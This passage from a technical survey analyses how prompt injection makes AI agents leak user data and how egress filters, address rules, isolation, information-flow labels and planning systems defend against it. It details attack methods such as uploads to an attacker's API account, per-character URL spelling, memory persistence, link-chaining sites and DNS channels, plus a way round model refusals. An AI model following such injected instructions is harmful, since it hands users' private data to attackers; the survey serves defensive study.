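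### What running JavaScript adds

In most of the leaks above, the model had to write the private text into an address or a message, and it could make a mistake each time it did so. A model that carried out each request correctly 95% of the time would complete 100 requests without an error only 0.6% of the time.

A script doesn't have this problem because it needs no further decisions from the model once it is running, as in Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome. It can split a secret into four or four thousand pieces and send them in order. It can also retry failed requests, or spread requests over an hour to attract less attention.

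A script can also send more data than a model can fit in a web address. Browsers and servers limit the length of an address, and the model has to generate every character it puts there. The script can copy a page's contents directly into the body of a request, which may hold megabytes, and it can keep reading the page as new messages arrive.

Ravia points out that a browser loading an image won't run code that comes back in its place, so EchoLeak could send out only what Copilot had already written into the address. By contrast, a script can read the server's reply and act on it if the server permits this, as an attacker's own server will. The attacker can then look at the first batch of data and choose what to take next.

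Check Point built a two-way connection of this kind in ChatGPT's Python environment, using DNS replies to carry commands in. The commands ran without passing through the model or appearing in the conversation, so the model's safety checks did not apply to them. JavaScript in a web page can do less than a command line. It normally stops when the user closes the tab, and the site's Content-Security-Policy may prevent it from contacting servers the policy doesn't list. But it can send data through the site itself, such as by emailing it from the user's webmail account.

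## Filtering outgoing requests

Egress filters are rules outside the model that limit which requests can leave the system. Their main advantage over instructions in the prompt is that they still apply when the model fully follows injected instructions.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues blocked every leak with a list of permitted hosts, although the model attempted one in all 30 runs. Their two prompt-level defences, even combined, let the secret leak in 17 of 30 runs.

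The list got a perfect score in a test it could hardly fail, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on it. The experiment shows that a filter can protect a model that has no resistance of its own, but it did not test what happens when the attacker uses a permitted host.

The filters in use differ in how much they let through. The table starts with the least strict.

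| Filter | Who enforces it | What it checks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host allow-list | A sandbox or proxy around the agent's tools | The host name in each request | Anything sent to a listed host, including to an attacker's account there |
| Content-Security-Policy | The user's browser, using a list from the site that served the page | The server, for each type of content or connection | Requests to listed servers, and usually a move to a new page |
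| Exact-address rule | The provider's server, before it fetches a page | The whole address | The agent's choice among acceptable addresses |
| No live requests | The provider's server or sandbox | Nothing, because it refuses all live requests | Any channel the provider overlooked or deliberately left open |

### Host allow-lists

A host allow-list names the servers an agent may contact. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) explains where to set one in Claude, Claude Code and Codex, and calls the list the primary defence against data theft through web requests. If an injection succeeds but the agent can't reach the attacker's server, the theft will probably fail.

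Filtering by host is difficult because many useful hosts accept content from anyone. A coding agent needs npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, to install software, but anyone with a free account can publish a package there. An injected agent could publish the user's data in an npm package or post it to a public page on GitHub. Blocking uploads while allowing downloads would help in both cases, but not with Google's document site, where a form can collect data without an upload, as in the Superhuman leak.

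Wildcards weaken the allowlist further. To let the agent reach one storage folder on Amazon's cloud, a developer might permit every address under amazonaws.com, but an attacker can rent space there too. PromptArmor recommends listing the exact host and denying everything else.

OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a filter that checks only the first address can approve a request that ends at the attacker's server. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings on the open web, and OpenAI worries that users will learn to click through them.

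### Uploading to the attacker's own account

Three published attacks on Claude used Anthropic's own API, a host the company had little reason to suspect. In October 2025, code that Claude ran in its sandbox could by default contact only a short list of hosts, mostly for installing packages. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, noted that Anthropic's API was first on the list.

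The API accepts file uploads, and the key sent with an upload determines which account receives the file. In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document containing an injection. Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it with a key the attacker had put in the document. The attacker then opened the file in their own account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes.

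The allow-list worked as intended, since the request went to a permitted host. The model was the other safeguard, and it often treated the key as suspicious and refused. Rehberger avoided these refusals by surrounding the upload with harmless code.

Rehberger reported the attack on 25 October through Anthropic's disclosure programme. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the programme's scope. Five days later it confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed the earlier closure on a mistake in its process.

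The upload route was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works on a user's own files. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described the same theft in Cowork. The user had connected a folder of property documents and uploaded a "skill" containing hidden text. Cowork then sent the attacker a loan estimate with partial social security numbers, without ever asking for approval. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in the same way in a separate test.

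TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict its access to files. As described, the update would limit which files an attacker could take through prompt injection, but would not limit where the attacker could send them.

In March, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described a third case that needed no connected files or tools. A link opened Claude with a prompt already filled in, part of it invisible to the user. When the user pressed Enter, Claude searched their past conversations for sensitive information and uploaded it to the attacker's account. The attack could also start from a Google advert. Google checked the advert's address by host name, and claude.com would forward visitors to any address, so the advert could display Anthropic's domain and still lead to the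 attacker's link.

Anthropic fixed the invisible prompt. According to Luz's post, last updated in late May, the other problems were still being addressed seven months after Rehberger's report.

Rehberger proposes letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The filter would then have to check the key as well as the host. HTTPS encrypts the key, so a filter that sees only host names can't check it. Anthropic would have to inspect the request before encryption or decrypt it on the way out. The same problem arises with any permitted service that accepts uploads, because an injection can supply the login for an attacker's account there.

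### Content-Security-Policy

A Content-Security-Policy is a set of rules that a website's server sends with a page and the user's browser enforces. It has separate lists of allowed servers for images, scripts, frames and the connections that scripts open. A chat site can therefore let its scripts contact only its own servers and allow images from only a few others, and the browser will block other connections and images before sending a request.

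Chat programs have used these policies mainly against images that leak data when the browser displays them. Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft and OpenAI in early 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a policy that generally prevented images from loading.

The browser checks the host again after each redirect, so it blocks redirects from a permitted server to the attacker's server. This check didn't stop EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because Teams and Bing fetched the attacker's address themselves instead of redirecting the browser. A company that writes such a policy has to know which of its permitted services will fetch an address on request.

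A policy also doesn't normally stop a script from navigating the tab to a new URL, and that URL can contain private text. The user might notice the page change, but by then the browser has sent the request.

The more basic limitation for agents is that each site sets its own policy. Anthropic can restrict what its chat page contacts, but when Claude in Chrome runs a script in a Gmail tab, Gmail's policy applies. Many sites have no policy.

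### OpenAI's rule on exact addresses

A short list of allowed hosts doesn't suit an agent meant to search the whole web, so OpenAI has tried to let ChatGPT visit any host while controlling the exact addresses it requests. OpenAI has revised this rule several times after researchers got around it.

OpenAI added the first version, a check called "url_safe", in December 2023. It didn't explain how the check decided that an address was safe. Rehberger worked out part of how it worked, found ways to bypass it, and noticed that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it.

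By June 2024, ChatGPT's browsing tool would open an address only if it appeared in the user's prompt, so an instruction to add the user's age to the end of an address failed. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) got around this restriction by hiding a complete address for each age bracket in a long piece of code that the victim would paste into the chat. ChatGPT opened the address that matched the user's age, and the request revealed the age bracket to the attacker.

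Schwartzman also found that ChatGPT would open a shortened version of any listed address. An attacker could use this to leak a postal code, with the length of each shortened address standing for one digit. Schwartzman reported both attacks through OpenAI's bug-reporting platform, where they were marked "non applicable".

In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware describes how it extended the idea to arbitrary text in September 2025. By then OpenAI had responded to ShadowLeak, an earlier attack on Deep Research, by stopping ChatGPT from adding anything to a URL. Radware sent an email containing a ready-made URL for each letter and digit, and one for spaces. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail, it read the email, found the private data and spelled it out by opening the matching URLs one at a time. OpenAI's servers sent the requests before the user saw any answer.

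Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also made a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. It told OpenAI that an improved version succeeded 100% of the time, though it doesn't give the number of attempts.

Another part of the attack made the leak permanent. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses if they were stored in its memory. Radware instead used a shared file to store in memory an instruction to reread the attacker's email whenever the user sent a message. ChatGPT then got the addresses from the email, so the restriction didn't apply.

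OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reported that ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link was in a public index or came from the user.

In January 2026 OpenAI set out the general rule that ChatGPT can automatically fetch an address only if a crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler is a program that explores the web as a search engine does and records public addresses, without access to any user's conversations or account. If the crawler hasn't recorded the address, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

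An address that was public independently of the conversation is very unlikely to have been built from the user's private data. The rule would have stopped the original ShadowLeak request, and it also stops ZombieAgent if the attacker's addresses are new.

But an attacker can publish 36 ordinary pages and wait for the crawler to find them. The owner of a large website may already have thousands of suitable pages in the index. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this remaining channel, which Rehberger first described in 2023.

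As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also accepts addresses in the user's own messages. That is reasonable when the user typed the address, but Schwartzman's victims would have pasted theirs without noticing, and the link in Claudy Day put hidden text into the user's message. Every OpenAI product that fetches addresses also has to apply the check. Rehberger doubts that every developer will know to add it, a concern partly supported by its earlier omission from the phone and desktop apps.

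### Anthropic's rule and The Memory Heist

Anthropic's web fetch tool instead checks where Claude got the address. When Anthropic released the tool in September 2025, Claude could fetch only addresses that the user had provided or that earlier searches and fetches had returned, not ones it had constructed itself. Willison (2025) singled out this safety rule as particularly interesting.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, the tool accepts addresses from tools that run in the developer's own software, but not from Claude's code sandbox, since Claude could otherwise use code to build an address. The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. Anthropic's servers enforce these rules.

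This rule needs no crawler and works on newly published pages. Its weakness was that it accepted links from pages Claude had already fetched, and an attacker can put any links on their own page.

In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) exploited this in Claude's ordinary chat program. Claude's memory feature gives it a summary of the user's recent conversations at the start of each new one and lets it search older ones when needed, so private data was available without a connected mailbox or unusual settings.

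Paul built a website where AI assistants were supposedly required to identify their user. The instructions were to spell out the answer by following one link per letter, and each page had links for the next letter. Claude did this, so its page requests sent Paul's name, employer and home town to his server, while the conversation on the screen looked normal.

In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) adds that the site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. A person who opened the same address to check it would have seen a different page.

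Every request satisfied the rule, because each address had appeared in a page Claude had fetched. The site generated new links as Claude browsed, so the attacker didn't need to prepare a page for every possible name. A ban on visiting the same address twice would not have stopped the attack either.

Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. It paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. The fix also limits ordinary research, since Claude can't go from an article to one of its references unless the user supplies the address or a search returns it. An attacker now has to get a set of pages into the search results, which is harder than writing links on one page but may still be possible.

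### How much a choice of address can reveal

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules stop an agent from writing private text into an address, but the agent can still choose which allowed address to open. If the attacker has N such addresses, each request can leak up to log₂(N) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request carries one character, or log₂(36) ≈ 5.2 bits. A 60-character query contains about 310 bits and takes 60 requests. With 4,096 addresses, each request carries 12 bits, so the same query takes 26 requests (310/12, rounded up). Adding an address for spaces, as Radware did, makes very little difference.

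A filter can also limit how often the agent visits each address or how many addresses it opens. The next table shows the effect on the 60-character query.

| Limit | 36 addresses | 4,096 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 requests | 26 requests |
| No repeat visits, requests arrive in order | About 27 characters at most | 26 requests |
| No repeat visits, order lost | Fewer than 7 characters | 39 requests |
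| Ten requests per prompt | 10 characters per prompt, so six prompts | 23 characters per prompt, so three prompts |

Banning repeat visits works well with the short list. The agent can use each of the 36 addresses only once, so its sequence of visits can carry at most about 140 bits. If the attacker can't tell the order, they learn only which addresses the agent visited, which is at most 36 bits. With 4,096 addresses, the ban achieves almost nothing because the agent can easily choose 26 different ones.

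An attacker can also get around the ban with Radware's method, which uses a separate set of addresses for each character position. Because each address includes its position, the order of the requests no longer matters. Leaking 60 characters this way takes 36 × 60 = 2,160 addresses. All of them would have to be in OpenAI's index, but that is not many pages for a large site.

Caching has much the same effect as banning repeated requests. If the provider keeps a copy of the page after the first visit, a second request for that address never reaches the attacker's server. Rehberger thinks keeping copies for a few minutes would probably be enough. Anthropic's web fetch tool caches pages, although Anthropic says in its documentation that this may change.

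A cap on the number of requests slows the leak, but the attack can resume when the user sends another message. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt when Schwartzman tested it in 2024. Anthropic's documentation lists no default cap for the web fetch tool, and developers have to set their own.

A model may not reach these theoretical limits. To use 12 bits per request, it has to convert the query into numbers from 0 to 4,095 without a mistake. Schwartzman found that ChatGPT couldn't reliably do even the simpler conversion for a postal code until the injection had it run a Python program. Giving each common word its own address would be easier. "Can my landlord evict me while I am being treated for cancer" has 60 characters but only 12 words, so it would take 12 requests if every word had an address.

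One request to either a "yes" address or a "no" address is enough to reveal whether the user mentioned cancer, and none of the limits in the table prevents that. Address rules are much better at protecting large files, because at 12 bits per request, leaking the 30 megabytes that fit in one upload to Anthropic's API would take 20 million requests.

### No live requests

The remaining leak disappears if the agent never causes a request to the attacker's server. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced a setting that does this in February 2026. With it on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Even if the attacker has thousands of pages in the store, they can't see which ones ChatGPT reads.

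Willison (2026) reported in *OpenAI Help* in June that the setting was reaching personal accounts, including free ones. It is optional. When it is on, search results may be old or missing, ChatGPT may not show images from the web, and Deep Research and agent mode don't work.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* also lists the setting's limits. An injection in a stored page can still distort an answer. In company-managed workspaces, connected apps keep working unless an administrator turns them off, and data can leak through any app that can write somewhere the attacker can read. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex. OpenAI says the setting substantially reduces the risk of data theft but doesn't guarantee that none will occur.

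A system can have a connection its designers forgot about, which is one reason for caution. For example, Check Point Research used DNS lookups to get data out of ChatGPT's Python environment. Each part of a domain name can hold 63 characters, so a single lookup could have carried the 60-character query that takes 60 requests with Radware's list.

### Requests that bypass the provider's server

OpenAI's and Anthropic's address rules work because the provider's server makes the request, or at least approves it first. A script in the user's browser can send requests without going through that server. The provider's server sends the browser a tool call containing JavaScript, the browser runs the code, and the code connects directly from the user's computer to another server. The provider's server receives only what the tool returns, which may look ordinary. If a web page registered the tool,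 the provider's server doesn't receive the code either, because the website supplied it directly to the browser.

A provider that inspects a script for suspicious addresses before sending it can miss some, because the script can put an address together while it runs or load more code from elsewhere, as Zenity's script did in the attack on Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's web fetch tool avoids the problem because it retrieves a page's text and doesn't support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser. An agent that works in the user's logged-in tabs can't do the same, because most of those sites depend on JavaScript.

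Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and running code, can normally access the network if the user approves. Lockdown Mode also removes this option. Restricting ChatGPT's web browsing to stored pages would not stop the code from making its own requests.

A filter for scripts that run in other websites has to be in the browser or on the network between it and the internet. A company's network filter can block unknown hosts, but it can't easily tell a script started by an agent from the site's own code. It also misses requests that the provider's servers make for the agent, so a company that uses agents both in the browser and on the provider's servers needs filters in both places. Neither the network filter nor the site's Content-Security-Policy helps much when a script in a webmail page emails the data to the attacker, because the browser contacts only the webmail site. Limiting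 the agent to the origins a task needs, which the next section covers, can at least keep it out of the mailbox when the task doesn't involve email.

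## Isolating tools, sites and sessions from one another

Isolation limits what the agent can read, where it can act and which text can influence its next tool call, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains less. An egress filter acts later, when the agent tries to make a request. Isolation also makes the agent less useful, because people want agents to use their logins and carry information between sites.

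### Removing logins and tools

The simplest form of isolation is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser instance, or in a minimal sandboxed engine, that can't reach the user's cookies, history or local storage, as Trail of Bits recommends. If an injected agent opens Gmail there, it gets a login page. It also can't log the user's main browser in to an attacker's account, because any cookies it sets stay in the separate browser. If a task needs an account, the user can log in there, but the agent then has access to that account.

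A separate browser doesn't protect the query, because the agent can still open an attacker's address with the query in it.

Trail of Bits also suggests replacing broad tools with one narrow tool per service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool. An injected agent with only that tool can't share files from Google Drive. But the agent may need dozens of these tools, and less common sites won't have one. An attacker can still get data out through a Gmail tool that can send mail.

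Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browsers to give each origin its own agent. The agent that reads Reddit would then have no access to the user's mail. This separation doesn't help if the hostile text and the private data are on the same site, as with the malicious Instagram message that Trail of Bits tested. Many tasks also involve several sites, so the agents would need a channel for passing information between them, and that channel would need its own rules.

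Without the script-running tool, the model has to carry out every step of an attack itself. Developers who use the tool for debugging would lose the most from its removal. Page-registered tools would still run code supplied by the website.

Removing a tool doesn't always remove the ability it provided. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could not navigate directly to a particular site, so it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

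### A list of origins for each chat

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that keeps the user's logins and tools but restricts requests according to what the agent has read. Every page that a tool loads adds its origin to a list for that chat, and every attached file counts as a separate origin.

- With no origin on the list, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- With one origin, it can send requests only to that origin.
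- With several, it can't send any, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news article and then for a reply to an email.

| Request | Origins on the list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | News site | The agent gives the summary |
| Reply to the email, with Gmail closed | News site | The agent can't open Gmail |
| Reply to the email, with Gmail already open in a tab | News site and Gmail | The agent can read the email and draft a reply, but can't send it |
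| Reply to the email in a new chat | Gmail | The agent sends the reply |

The user can do both jobs by starting a new chat, but must copy the summary across if the reply needs it. Web search is a bigger problem. Trail of Bits counts it as several origins because the results contain text from many sites. Taken literally, the rule would let the agent search but not open any results.

A new chat also has to start without text from the old one. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Comet could draw on earlier chats from other tabs. Near the end of the experiments, Comet listed animals from test pages it had seen throughout. The researchers warn that a false phone number from a phishing page could reappear when the user later asks how to contact their bank. The rule would therefore also need to track where remembered text came from.

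The rule would have stopped the attack in which Trail of Bits took a user's name from one site and leaked it through another. It would not stop an email that tells the agent to forward other messages, since all the requests go to Gmail. It can also fail to protect the query. If the agent's first page belongs to an attacker, the attacker's site is the only origin on the list, and the rule allows the agent to send the query there if an injection on the page tells it to.

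SOPGuard, the defence in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, labels data with the origin it came from and applies the same label to anything the agent writes using that data. If the agent tries to write labelled data to a different origin, SOPGuard asks the user for approval instead of blocking the request, so the email reply could go ahead once the user confirmed it. In the open-source browser BrowserOS, SOPGuard eliminated unauthorised transfers between origins on the researchers' own benchmark. It increased running time by 2% to 6%, with no statistically significant drop in completed tasks.

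### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for Gemini in Chrome lets the agent use several sites in one task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "gating function" that decides which origins are relevant to the task and sorts them into read-only origins, which the agent can read, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. Chrome does not show the model frames from any other origins, such as unrelated adverts.

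The agent could handle both the summary and the email in one chat if the news site were read-only and Gmail read-writable. An injection in the article could not make the agent act on the user's bank account unless the gating function approved the bank's site, but it could still influence what the agent writes in Gmail.

The agent's planning model can propose new origins during the task. A separate model checks each one for relevance before Chrome opens it, including when a page navigates by itself. Chrome also limits model-written addresses to known public ones, much as OpenAI does.

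Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker partly answers this by explaining that the gating functions never receive untrusted web content. But the planning model does, and an injection could make it propose an origin that sounds relevant. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome got a user to approve Google Drive in much the same way, and a gating function that receives only the user's request and the proposed site could make the same mistake. Parker gives no error rates.

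The first version also tracked only the read-writable set, unlike the full design, so it limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. This may explain why Gemini could read a frame from another origin in the University of Washington tests.

### Allowing only the requests a task needs

Permission to use a whole site is often too broad. An agent allowed to use Gmail can delete messages as well as answer them. ceLLMate, a research system from the University of California San Diego and the company AI Sequrity, limits an agent to specific operations.

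Meng and colleagues do this by checking the HTTP requests that result from clicks. Doing it by restricting the clicks themselves would be hard, because a click in the same place can open a message or delete it, depending on the page. By contrast, one type of request to the code-hosting site GitLab always adds a login key to the user's account. Each website publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists its requests and what they do.

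Before the agent reads any pages, a language model selects from prewritten policies based on the user's request. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then blocks every request the policies don't allow. A policy can include conditions, such as a $50 limit on an Amazon order. It can also limit the number of orders, since an agent hijacked by prompt injection could otherwise place two orders for $49 each.

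The extension guarantees that even a fully hijacked agent can't make a request outside the policies. To test this, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, for example by deleting a project or adding an attacker's login key. The policies allowed only reading and writing issues, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks. This shows that the extension enforces its policies, but the test included no attacks that use only allowed operations.

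The ceLLMate extension made pages load 7% to 15% more slowly. The models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category, but Meng and colleagues don't measure how many tasks an agent completes with ceLLMate running. The user also has to name the websites, so the request "purchase a coffee maker" gives the agent no access to any shop. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that the system burdens web developers and depends on their policies being correct.

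ceLLMate doesn't track what data a request contains. If the agent may comment on an issue, an injection can make it put private text in the comment. If the user sends the agent to an untrusted site, the agent can also pass that site anything in its context. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection is then the model's own training.

Because the extension works inside the browser, it could also check ordinary requests from scripts. Meng and colleagues did not test this because they assume the agent can only click, type and navigate. A script might get around the checks by using WebSockets, long-lived connections that ceLLMate doesn't inspect. It might also change the on-page price that a spending limit relies on.

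### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control restricts the content of requests by labelling data and checking the labels before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

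When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result:

R(x and y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both. FIDES blocks a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, if untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. It also lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

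One untrusted email would normally make the whole context untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable that the planning model can't read. To send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planning model calls a second model, which has no tools, to write the summary into another variable. The planning model then sends that variable without reading its contents. WebMCP-Phalanx divides work between two models in a similar way.

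Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using the older model GPT-4o. With an ordinary agent, 152 injection attacks succeeded. With FIDES, 21 succeeded without its rules and none with them. The rules made both kinds of agent complete fewer tasks, even when there was no attack.

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
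|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES generally completes more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules, but it still completes only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Some of these failures are intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is also how an injection works. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

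The guarantee covers data that the agent copies directly, but not information revealed by which tool call it makes, so an attacker who can watch the calls may still learn something. The same kind of gap allows the leaks in which an agent spells out a secret by choosing among permitted addresses.

Web pages don't label their content, and one origin often mixes a shop's own text, customer reviews and the user's saved card details. In October 2026, Zverev, Kim and colleagues proposed in *SPIDES* that website operators label individual parts of each page. The user lists the sites whose labels the browser should trust, and the browser treats everything from other sites as untrusted. If an action would break a rule, SPIDES asks the user.

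To test SPIDES, the researchers built 28 imitation websites with 56 tasks, 22 of which required moving information between sites. They let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text, which is a harder test than a normal injection. None of the 56 attacks succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models. Against SOPGuard, 53% to 73% succeeded, partly because it allows leaks within one origin, such as private account details posted in a public comment. Agents using SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model.

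The result of zero depends on correct labels, which the researchers supplied for every part of their test sites. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats anything without a label as trusted and public. If a shop forgets to label its reviews, SPIDES will treat an injection in one of them as the shop's own text. Zverev and colleagues also exclude cross-site scripting, assuming that websites defend against it effectively.

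### A plan made before reading anything

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, has a model write the entire plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. According to Trail of Bits, this model writes the plan as a program, and a second model without tools extracts information from untrusted content. Each piece of data carries a record of its sources and permitted recipients. An interpreter runs the program and checks these records before every tool call.

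If the user asks the agent to tell Anna they can come on Friday, the plan might be to find Anna's latest email and reply to its sender. Hidden text in the email can't add a step that forwards the mailbox. CaMeL's data policies can also block a planned email that would send a confidential document to the wrong person. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox permitting email can't distinguish such an email from a legitimate one.

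The design doesn't suit requests such as "do what Anna's email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises writing the plans in a restricted form of Python and recommends a simpler language designed for security. Python features such as exceptions make it difficult to analyse a plan in advance or guarantee where information will flow.

Planning is much harder when the agent has to use a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL for this by having the planning model prepare for different situations, such as a cookie banner that may or may not appear. The average plan grew from 52 lines of code and about 5 tool calls on AgentDojo to 213 lines and 41 calls.

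Foerster and colleagues report that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation, and counted a task as completed if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, which is closer to what a user would experience, the figure was 28%.

The adapted system guarantees only that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because policies for clicks are difficult to write. This allows an attack they call branch steering, which misleads the agent about which part of the plan to follow. In their example, an advert contains a fake cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the advert, which opens the attacker's site. Two extra checks, which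 compared the screenshot with the page's code or consulted other models, did not reliably stop such attacks.

COBRA, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), combines a fixed plan with a modified version of ceLLMate's request checks. The planning model specifies which sites, operations and values each branch of the plan may use. On the paper's own benchmark, attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against an adapted version of CaMeL. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs without an attack.

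COBRA's effect on task completion is clearer on OSWorld-MCP, a related benchmark where agents can also use MCP tools. With Sonnet 5 as the only model, an ordinary agent completed 184 of 361 tasks and COBRA completed 140, about a quarter fewer. With Kimi K2.5, the ordinary agent completed 152 and COBRA completed 92. Agents had up to five attempts at each task, and COBRA checked only which hosts they contacted.

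Checking only which host an agent contacts is often not enough to stop an attack. In a test using attacks on GitLab and Reddit, COBRA without sitemaps blocked all five attacks that contacted another site, but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already using. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19. Many websites may not want to publish sitemaps, so Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler to create them. The crawler found every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks.

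COBRA also depends on the planning model setting the right limits. The researchers checked 30 cases by hand and found the limits correct in 28. In one of the other two, the limits would have allowed an unauthorised operation.

### Which designs protect the query

Most of these designs protect data from other sites better than they protect the query.

| Design | Data from other logged-in sites | The query, if a page contains an injection |
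|---|---|---|
| Browser without logins | The agent can't read it | No protection |
| Origin list for each chat | The agent can't send it to another origin | The agent can send it to the injected page's site if that is the only origin |
| Agent Origin Sets | The agent can enter it only on sites approved for writing | Same limit |
| ceLLMate | It can leave only in permitted requests | Same limit |
| FIDES and SPIDES | It can go only to permitted readers | Public by default, so any site may receive it |
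| CaMeL and COBRA | It can leave only through planned steps, subject to the policies | An injection can't add a step that sends it |

Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trusted and public, although FIDES allows other labels. The FIDES rule on consequential actions could still stop an injection from sending the query, but only if the policy counts a web request as consequential. SPIDES also starts with a context labelled trusted and public.

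Labelling the query as private would make most web tasks impossible. Suppose a user asks whether their landlord can evict them during cancer treatment, and only the user and a search engine may read the query. Everything the model writes afterwards gets the same label, because the query influences all of it. The agent could run the search, but it would need the user's approval to open a legal advice site, because that site isn't a permitted reader.

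SPIDES offers a partial solution for details that the model doesn't need to read. For example, the user can put a passport number in a separate document labelled for one airline, and the agent can then enter the number on the airline's site without seeing it. This doesn't work for the cancer question, because the model has to read the question to know what to search for.

CaMeL and COBRA protect the query best against injections. The planning model decides where the query goes before it reads any web pages, and COBRA also limits the destinations in case an attacker steers the agent into the wrong branch. But the planning model can still include more of the query than a search needs.

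Neither system stops a malicious tool from obtaining the query through a request in its description, as in ContextLeak. The planning model reads the description and may put the query in the plan. COBRA uses only descriptions the user has approved and requires new approval if they change, but ContextLeak's descriptions look legitimate from the start.

Zingrillo and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested COBRA on 1,223 attacks through MCP tools. It blocked all 1,210 that changed which tool the agent called or what arguments it passed. In the other 13, the call looked exactly like a legitimate one and the harm happened on the tool's server, where COBRA could not detect it.

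## Model training, detection and user approval

Filters and isolation mostly apply fixed rules, so a request that satisfies the rules goes through even if an injection caused it. For example, if an agent is allowed to send email, an injection can make it send one the user didn't want. Recognizing such requests takes judgement, which can come from the model itself, a second model that checks its inputs or tool calls, or the user.

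### Training the model

Companies train a model to resist injection using examples that pair an attack with the right response. Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on realistic tasks containing injections that an automated attacker had written to obtain sensitive information. The right response was always to ignore the injection and do what the user had asked. Google DeepMind reports that attacks then succeeded less often, with no significant drop in performance on normal tasks.

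Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that closely resembles stealing a user's query. The attacker writes an injection without knowing the conversation, and the attack succeeds only if it extracts sensitive information from it. In one version, a second model proposes injections and uses scores from the target system to improve them.

Training works best against attacks that resemble the ones a company has already found. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Atlas an adversarially trained model and set up a "rapid response loop" to find and fix new flaws, ITPro reported.

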